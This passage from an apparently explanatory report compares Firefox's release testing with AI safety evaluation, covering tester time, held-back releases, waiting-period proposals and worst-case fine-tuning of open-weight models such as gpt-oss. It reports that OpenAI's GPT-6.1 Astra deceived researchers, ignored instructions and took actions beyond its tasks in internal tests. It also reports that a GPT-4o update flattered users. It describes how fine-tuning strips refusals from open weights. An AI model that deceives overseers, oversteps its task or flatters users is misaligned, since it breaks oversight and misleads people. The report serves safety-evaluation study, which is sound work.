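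Size was the clearest warning sign of a faulty uplift. The median faulty uplift to Beta changed 141 lines, compared with 32 for the median clean one. For the public release, the medians were 108 and 27. On Aurora and Beta, faulty uplifts also tended to involve more complicated code, more parts of the browser, and files that developers had changed often.

More surprisingly, faulty uplifts tended to come from more experienced developers. The release managers guessed that these developers get the hardest problems. "If you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign," one said. The researchers add that managers may trust experienced developers too readily and overlook risks in their work.

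The 2019 paper compared the faults with the problems the patches were meant to solve. The faults were worse in 37.5% of faulty uplifts to Beta, or about 3% of all uplifts to that channel. There were no such cases among the public-release uplifts examined, but that sample was small. About 4% of uplifted patches failed to resolve the original problem and needed more work. The share was highest for the public release, at 5.6%, where developers often faced crashes they could not reproduce and had to try fixes that might not work.

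More testing would probably have prevented only some of the faults. Castelluccio and colleagues counted a fault as possibly preventable if someone other than its reporter could reproduce it and it either affected a widely used feature, website or set-up or appeared in Firefox's automatic usage data. A quarter of the faults from Beta uplifts and 30% of those from public-release uplifts met this standard. On these figures, about 2 in every 100 uplifts caused a fault that fuller testing might have caught. That risk seems worth taking to fix a serious crash or security flaw weeks earlier, provided Mozilla can repair the damage afterwards.

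### What carries over to AI models

None of these researchers studied AI models, so the lessons for AI depend on how similar AI models are to the software they studied. The most useful lesson is probably that testers can run more tests while covering less of the product. Mozilla's testers completed more runs per day but checked far fewer features. An AI developer could likewise run more evaluations each month but cover fewer risk areas, and a count of its tests would not show the drop in coverage.

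Firefox's experience also suggests which tests are most at risk. Mozilla cut back on manual tests because people had to run them again for each release. Many AI benchmarks are automated, so a developer can repeat them for the cost of the computing time. Expert red-teaming and human uplift studies are harder to speed up, and a developer in a hurry might drop them while keeping all its benchmarks. It could hire contractors, as Mozilla did, but specialists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen are much scarcer than people who can test a browser.

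#### Changes in a model are harder to locate

Mozilla could narrow its tests because most changes to a browser affect only part of it. If a developer changes how Firefox draws fonts, testers can read the new code, see which features depend on it and skip the password manager. This gives them a sensible place to start, although they will sometimes be wrong about what a change affects, as the faulty uplifts show.

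Retraining a model can change many of its weights at once, and nobody can reliably tell from the new weights which behaviours will differ. Training a model to write better code may also change how often it refuses harmful requests or how well it explains chemistry, and testing only its coding would miss both changes. Developers run the same risk if they reuse old test results for a new version, assuming that only the behaviours they meant to change are different.

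The size of a change is also a weaker guide to risk in AI models than in conventional software. A Firefox release manager could be more suspicious of a 140-line patch than a 30-line one, but a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. One compromise is to run quick tests in every risk area and then study the areas where scores have changed. This would still miss a danger that the quick tests don't measure.

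The comparison works better for software around the model. If a developer changes only a filter that blocks certain requests, the model's weights stay the same, and so does the information stored in them. Testers can then reasonably concentrate on the filter.

#### Misuse does not report itself

Firefox's release channels worked well for finding crashes, but early users of an AI model are unlikely to report their own misuse. Deception is also hard to catch, because a user who believes a false answer doesn't know there is anything to report.

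Having more users does not necessarily help a developer find these faults. Ten million users may be almost certain to encounter a one-in-a-million fault, but the developer learns nothing if none of them reports it. The developer of a closed model can partly make up for this by looking for suspicious requests on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model normally sees none of the requests people run on their own machines.

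#### Published weights cannot rely on a later fix

Mozilla could accept some faults in each version because the next was at most a few weeks away, and it could deliver a fix sooner through an uplift. The developer of a closed model is in a similar position.

An open-weight developer can publish corrected weights too, and this works for ordinary faults because people who want a more reliable model will download the new one. But if the fault is that the model gives dangerous help, the people who want that help will keep the old copy. Many Firefox users also stayed on old versions, even though hardly any of them had a reason to prefer the faults.

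Staged release is the closest an open-weight developer can come to Firefox's channels. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 this way and had two chances to find problems while it could still withdraw the model. However, Firefox's beta users ran almost the same program that the public would get, whereas people who use a hosted model see it only with its safeguards in place. A developer can therefore host a model for a long time without incident and still learn little about how dangerous it could become after someone modifies it.

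## Have faster AI releases shortened safety evaluation?

Some outside testers had months to test OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Since late 2024, outside testers have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a new model from a large developer. Within that range, testing times have risen and fallen without following the pace of releases. Almost all the public figures concern outside testers, because developers publish less about how long their own staff spend testing.

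### How often the leading closed developers release models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all number their models, and a new whole number normally marks a new generation.

| Developer | First release in each generation | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 (September 2026) | 29, 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 14, 13 |
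| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), Gemini 2 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (by October 2026) | 12, 11, at most 11 |

All three companies now start a new generation about once a year. That is faster than before for OpenAI, slower for Anthropic and about the same for Google.

Intermediate versions have come more quickly. OpenAI took 14 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, with one notable update in between. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it within weeks with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. OpenAI cancelled that version and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Over the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 ten weeks after that.

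Whether AI releases have sped up depends on what counts as a release, as it did with Firefox's minor updates. Intermediate versions count for safety testing because retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that aren't reflected in its version number.

### How long outside testers get

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model. Public documents show a similar fall. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, compiles statements about testing time from model cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

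The testers in the table below include METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how well models work on their own; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers about 7 months ahead |
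| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR, 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR, about 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR, 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR, 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR, 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK institute, at most 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR, 2 weeks |
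| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute, 8 days; US center, 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute, 3 working days; US center, 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, 8 days |

The earliest entries exaggerate the fall. OpenAI's statement about GPT-4 gives the date when it started looking for testers, and we can infer little from it about how long any of them had the model. The figure for GPT-4o runs from the start of red-teaming to the launch, when testers worked with changing snapshots, some from before OpenAI had finished training. The later entries mostly describe one organisation running a planned set of tests. A fair comparison would probably still show a fall, since the *Financial Times* also reported one, but it would be smaller than the drop from seven months to one week.

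Testers of the same model can also have very different amounts of time. The newspaper's "days" and METR's three weeks both describe o3. (OpenAI's system card gives 15 days for this work, which matches METR's figure if OpenAI was counting working days.)

Following one tester over time is more informative. METR had six days with o1-preview, a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks each with o3 and GPT-5, and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time with OpenAI's models therefore grew during 2025, even though o3 came out only seven weeks after GPT-4.5. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 but three working days with Opus 4.6, although Anthropic left a longer gap before Opus 4.6. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if short gaps between releases were the main cause of short tests. However, these are only a handful of models, and they exclude every model whose developer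 didn't disclose a testing time.

Most of these periods are much shorter than the 20 business days in the European Commission's Code of Practice. GPT-5 came closest among the recent models. METR received it on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on 7 August, and reported preliminary results on 1 August. Giving outside evaluators less time doesn't by itself break the Code, because the developer's own staff may have started much earlier.

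### What outside testers could use

In a survey for its late-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for the longest continuous period that any outside tester had received before release. OpenAI reported two to three weeks for GPT-5, Google reported three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. These are maximums, so a typical tester may have had much less time. xAI did not name its testers, which makes its answer hard to check. The comparison has no entry on outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

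Google gave its testers more time than OpenAI did, but less access. Google's testers could send requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off, but the model was still trained to refuse. OpenAI gave at least one tester a "helpful-only" version, without that training, and let testers use final launch candidates as well as early snapshots. A tester may well learn more about dangerous abilities from two weeks with a helpful-only model than from five weeks with one that keeps refusing.

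Anthropic gave the UK institute an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. According to miclchen's list, Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since reported that the company is working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Such evaluators could follow a model through training, so it would matter less when the company sends a finished version to outsiders.

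### How a fast schedule can weaken testing

#### Less time for new tests

Deadlines most restrict tests that evaluators still have to design. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop.

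Twelve days would have been enough to repeat a standard benchmark many times. But Anthropic's users did not get an independent opinion on whether the model deceives people, which is one of the harder things for a developer to judge alone.

#### Reusing the results of an earlier model

A developer can save time by relying on tests of an earlier, similar model. The EU's Code, for example, normally requires outside evaluation but exempts a model "already proven comparably safe", as the Future of Life Institute summarises it.

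In 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tied full assessments to how far a model had advanced rather than to each release. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed, or when six months of further improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. Google DeepMind's first policy, from May 2024, aimed for an assessment at every sixfold increase in effective compute or every three months of such improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies.

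Under rules like these, a developer can make several releases between two full assessments. Anthropic made three releases in just over four months in the winter of 2025–26, so a six-month limit alone would have required only one full assessment for all three. Outside groups did test each release.

How much testing a fast release schedule can remove depends on which earlier model the developer compares each new version with. Suppose each version does 10% better than the last on some dangerous task, and the developer runs full tests only when a model is at least 25% better than the one it is compared with. If the developer always compares with the previous version, no new version will trigger the full tests, and the sixth will be 77% better at the task than the last fully tested model. If the developer compares with the last fully tested model instead, the third new version will be 33% better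 and will trigger the tests.

If a developer decides whether a new model needs full testing by comparing it with the previous version, faster releases make every step look small. If the developer compares it with the last fully tested model instead, splitting the same progress into more releases doesn't reduce the number of full tests much. Another problem is that the developer has to know how much better the new model is at the dangerous task before deciding whether to test for it.

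#### Cards that come late or never

The team that tests a model often has to write up the results too, and a busy team may leave this until after the launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

A late card keeps outsiders from checking the tests while people are deciding whether to use the model, even if the tests were done on time. When developers release a new version every few weeks, the card may describe a model they are about to replace. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 also shows how reuse and missing cards can occur together. A company that decides a model is too similar to earlier ones to need full testing may also decide that there is too little to report, and then readers can't check whether the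 models were similar.

Labels like "preview" and "experimental" also make it harder to tell whether a model was tested before release. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May, more than a month after the public could first try the model. Google could still truthfully say that the testing came before the full launch.

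### Can automation make up for lost days?

Developers can reply that calendar time is the wrong thing to measure, because computers now do more of the testing. A benchmark that takes a month on one machine can finish in a day on 30 machines. AI models can also write test questions, pose as malicious users and read thousands of answers.

AI has probably sped up the running of fixed sets of safety tests, though the evidence is indirect. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. Running a fixed set of safety tests involves similar work, such as writing code and analysing results.

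Developers can also cover more in a short testing period by using more testers. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside groups and platforms that worked on GPT-5, covering biological, chemical and cyber risks, deception and ways around the safeguards. One of them, Microsoft's red team, used more than 70 experts over several weeks, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

But some parts of testing are harder to speed up. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days, 12 for running automated tests and 8 for people to design them and interpret the results. Making the automated part ten times faster cuts the total to about 9 days, and speeding it up further can't bring the total below 8. Apollo's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 was in the part done by people. Human uplift studies also take as long as their participants need.

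Newer models may also need longer tests. If developers expect a model to work alone for a week, a one-afternoon test can't show how it behaves after several days. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, pointed out in September 2026 that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. Testing groups of several sizes takes much more work than testing one agent.

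AI assistance speeds up model development as well as testing. If it doubles the speed of both, testers can do the same amount of work on each model in half the time, but that is enough only if each new model needs no more testing than the last.

### Releases that developers held back in 2026

Companies delayed or cancelled models in several cases in 2026, despite fast release schedules. The cases differed in who made the decision and whether it gave testers more time.

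#### GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

In June the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The request followed talks with two White House offices, one of which deals with cybersecurity, and arose from concern that a capable model could be misused.

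Nobody had announced a specific alarming test result. The request also delayed OpenAI by less than three months, since the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. A staged release like this lets the developer and the government watch a limited number of users, but those users are trusted partners, who are unlikely to attempt the misuse that officials feared.

That same month, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic could comply only because the model was closed.

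#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September is the clearest case of testing stopping a release. Gangwar, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

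The company had launched three models that month and still found a serious problem in the fourth before users got it. Its fast schedule may have made the decision to hold the model back easier, as Firefox's did for its developers, because another version was on the way. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so users waited perhaps about a month longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several researchers welcomed the cancellation, with some reservations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, so that they wouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily remove the cause.

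That warning matters more when the replacement comes soon. A developer with a few weeks to repair a model can easily check whether it passes the old tests, but checking whether it still deceives people in other situations requires new tests, which take longer to design. The cancellation also doesn't show how often OpenAI's tests miss faults, because a model that passed despite a hidden fault would have been released.

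#### Anthropic's pause

On 30 November Anthropic announced two measures that are easy to confuse. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also lists the pause and the delay separately.

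The training delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic may extend it if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, and that its purpose was to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Dozens had already moved.

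As Amodei pointed out, six weeks is a long time for a company whose rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. But starting training later doesn't by itself give testers longer with the finished model. Anthropic could start in January, finish six weeks later than planned and still give outsiders only three working days. The extra staff and the pause in launches are more likely to make testing deeper, but in early December it was too soon to see results from either.

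The pause weakens the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. In July the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Four months later Anthropic paused without waiting for the others.

### Testing before a company uses its own model

Developers now use models to write code and help with research well before customers get them, and they can continue to do so during a pause in public releases. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing timed to a public launch therefore comes too late for some risks. An employee could misuse the model, the model could act against the company's wishes, or a thief could steal its weights.

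Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not opened it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. In the late-2025 survey, OpenAI reported that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after the model was already in broad internal use. xAI and Z.AI reported that outside tests of their models finished before broad internal use. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use.

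#### A fixed waiting period

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposed a minimum wait before a company may use a new model. The company would save checkpoints (copies of the model's weights) throughout training. For each checkpoint it wanted to use, it would send an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. During the wait that followed, the company could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Lawmakers would set the length of the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.

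The hash would identify the version testers had examined, information that is often missing from today's reports. The wait would apply once any checkpoint in a model family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer couldn't avoid it by improving the model in many small steps.

Training could continue during the wait, so versions could overlap as they did at Firefox, and the rule would not necessarily slow the release schedule. Wang considered blocking further training too, but decided against it because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also cause research ideas to pile up during the wait and produce a sudden jump afterwards.

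Wang acknowledges that a 10-day wait could miss problems that take a long time to appear, such as those involving groups of agents, long tasks or a model's memory of earlier work. The wait might therefore have to get longer as models improve. A developer could also wrongly declare that a model isn't capable enough for the rule to apply, and Wang leaves the penalty for this undecided. An auditor could allow early use of a checkpoint in an emergency, such as when a company needs a corrected model to counter one that is already doing damage, but this exception would carry the same kind of risk as Mozilla's urgent patches.

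Ten calendar days contain only six to eight working days, less than half of what the EU's Code considers appropriate. A company could also spend the wait repeating old benchmarks, or give outsiders no access, unless the law said what the testing must include.

#### What a longer wait would cost

Amodei has proposed that the law require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. That is 10 working days, about what outside testers often get now. A 60-day wait would give them about 43 working days, roughly twice the 20 in the Code.

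Amodei's wait is mainly meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too much, and extra testing time is a side benefit. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated its effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. They present this as a weakness, since Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. For testing it is closer to an advantage, because each model could get two months of examination while slowing progress fairly little. The estimates depend on the forecasting model, and nobody has tried such a rule.

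Another version of the rule would have the public test models. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, suggests requiring a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor. Many users would then find faults that a small team had missed. AI Futures Notes had similarly argued that delaying only the public release could make things worse, because the company would keep using the model to build stronger ones while outsiders knew less about it.

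The objection is that people could misuse a publicly available model, and AI Futures Notes accepts that holding back one capable of helping with a catastrophic attack probably lowers the risk in the short term. Ninety days of public availability would also come too late to protect anyone from a model whose developer had published its weights. Waiting before release would suit such a model better, because testers could still find a reason not to publish it.

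## What must be tested before model weights are published?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to test both the version it plans to release and what other people could turn it into. The main method is a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer trains a private copy to be as dangerous as possible and measures what it can do. OpenAI published the most detailed example when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The results supported the release, partly because rivals had just published open-weight models of similar ability.

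### Why testing the released model is not enough

Filters on the developer's servers help protect a closed model, but they do not come with downloaded weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can easily switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Users can also train away a model's refusals, which can greatly change its test scores. One of OpenAI's biology tests requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss-120b scored about zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a copy OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored higher than the experts.

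Casper and colleagues conclude that developers must test open-weight models under the kinds of tampering they will face after release. Fine-tuning is the best-studied kind. Others include deleting some of the weights, editing them directly and merging the model with another. Developers who test only the released version may miss dangerous abilities, and they have a reason to add superficial safeguards that improve test results but disappear after a little further training. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

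Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. They note that a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which anyone else could then download and run. Because one such team is enough, the risk remains even if few people have the skill or hardware to retrain a very large model. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards.

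The tests should also give the model tools. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers supplied a document containing the answers. A developer that removes dangerous material from its training data therefore still needs to check what the model can do with a search engine.

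Closed models need some of the same testing, because people find ways around their safeguards too. But the developer of a closed model can count its filters and account bans as part of the defence, provided they work.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model in mid-July 2025. On 11 July, Sam Altman announced a delay, writing that "we need time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*, 2025). Aidan Clark, who worked on the release, explained the higher standard by saying "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not later retire the model (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI released the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late. In its model card, OpenAI does not link any particular test to the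 delay.

#### Two questions about the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what OpenAI calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The second is whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open-weight models in general.

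The first question concerns absolute risk, since the answer doesn't depend on what other companies have released. The second concerns marginal risk.

OpenAI also tracks whether a model could help to improve AI itself. It ran ordinary tests in this third area but no worst-case fine-tuning, because it judged gpt-oss to be far below the High threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

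#### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team with good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on one.

OpenAI played this role with its own best training methods. It first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without noticeably damaging its other abilities. It then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI kept both versions private and published only an outline of the training, so that the paper would not serve as a manual.

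#### The comparison models and results

The main closed model in the comparison was OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what someone might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

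| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the other three | Three percentage points lower on professional-level hacking challenges |
| Existing open-weight models | Generally the strongest, but another model came close on most tests | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better at long answers about threats, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline, but it solved none of five simulated network attacks unaided |

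Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss had not refused the test tasks to begin with, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow operations or abandoning a promising approach.

More attempts could make up for some of this weakness. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker using a private computer to search published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on someone else's network would probably attract attention.

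SecureBio tested the fine-tuned biology model separately. On SecureBio's four benchmarks, the model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In a wider set of tests that included design tasks and manual red-teaming, it was less reliable than o3 and its answers had less depth.

The results also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Casper and colleagues report that other researchers have had more success with filtering, so its effectiveness may depend on how thoroughly developers apply it.

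### How the results affected the decision

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area, even after fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights, and that OpenAI also considered likely threats and available safeguards.

The cybersecurity result left a wide margin for error, but the biology result was closer. According to METR, which reviewed the method, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below the expert baseline of 54% on this test. Much of the case that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended on one kind of laboratory skill. OpenAI did add a second test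 of that skill, using procedures not available online, and every model scored below the experts on it too.

New models from other developers changed OpenAI's assessment of whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do. OpenAI had first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available to it for comparison, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with gpt-oss in biology. It concluded that the release would not be a significant advance, though the same model might have looked like a larger step a few weeks earlier.

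This comparison was uneven, mostly in ways that made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser, and generally tested the rival models without either. The rivals' worst cases were therefore probably more dangerous than their scores suggested, so gpt-oss would have added less risk. However, on the new test of laboratory skill, gpt-oss clearly beat the other open-weight models even before the extra training.

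### What METR could check

METR reviewed OpenAI's method but did not test gpt-oss. OpenAI gave it an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of some tests. The preliminary results and the transcripts came from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. According to OpenAI, the outside reviewers could also question the researchers in a one-hour session.

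OpenAI asked only for suggestions that would improve elicitation or add tests. The suggestions had to concern catastrophic risks and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

METR made 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR classed one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

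Some of the changes were substantial. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had made models look more capable than they were, so OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again. It also gave gpt-oss more training in finding faults in laboratory procedures, which made the worst case more demanding on the skill that kept the model below the experts.

OpenAI received 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to let the model make several attempts at every test and choose the best, because it had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA, which a reviewer considered an imperfect guide to real laboratory problems, saying that this would leave a major gap in the tests.

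METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology before testing, but didn't reveal what they were or why it had chosen them. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored a little below o3 on most tests, but not how far below the thresholds either model was.

The review also took place under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft and final papers from its discussion of the thresholds. METR did so and reported that its conclusions stayed the same.

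### What a developer's worst case can miss

Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as a way to get a tighter upper bound on what a model can do. A better attempt might still show that the model can do more, and OpenAI describes the hacking results in its card as likely "lower bounds".

Wallace and colleagues list several ways their work may have fallen short. Their training dataset was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. They used simple software tools, although other researchers have had better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. They also did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out, which might teach it more than practice at answering questions.

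However, few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods, so its test probably overestimated what most of them could achieve that year. This becomes less certain with time, because people can keep the weights for years and apply training methods, data and tools that did not exist when OpenAI tested the model. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month, with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If someone discovers a much better way to fine-tune gpt-oss, OpenAI can repeat its test but cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

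The choice of attacker also matters. METR mentions that a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish its own weights, which other people could then develop further. The start-up could make the model more dangerous without intending harm, and OpenAI's imagined attacker did not cover this case.

More exhaustive testing would help, but a developer cannot try every combination of fine-tuning data, length and method. Casper and colleagues report that safeguards which withstand one kind of tampering can fail against another, and researchers do not yet know which combinations a developer can safely skip. They also have no standard set of tampering tests, so two developers could both report a worst case after very different amounts of testing.

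### A later test from Thinking Machines Lab

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, has since reported such tests for Inkling, a large model, and the smaller Inkling-Small. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small's on 30 July.

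Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out the models' worst-case abilities. It credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of study. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI examined weapons-related and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. Apollo's tests cover loss of control, which OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss did not.

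Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company used versions with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do in weapons-related areas and hacking. This is only the first half of what OpenAI did, because it reveals abilities a model already has without adding new ones. The card gives scores for how well the released model refuses harmful requests but none for the versions with refusals suppressed, so it is much less useful than OpenAI's paper to someone who wants to check the conclusion.

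The company based its decision to publish on marginal risk, concluding that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model would make existing dangers easier to exploit, since Inkling can process images and sound and is easy to customise. This addition is useful because two models with the same test scores may differ in how much work an attacker has to do. Wallace and colleagues had listed ease of fine-tuning among the factors their own comparison left out.

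### What happens when open models improve

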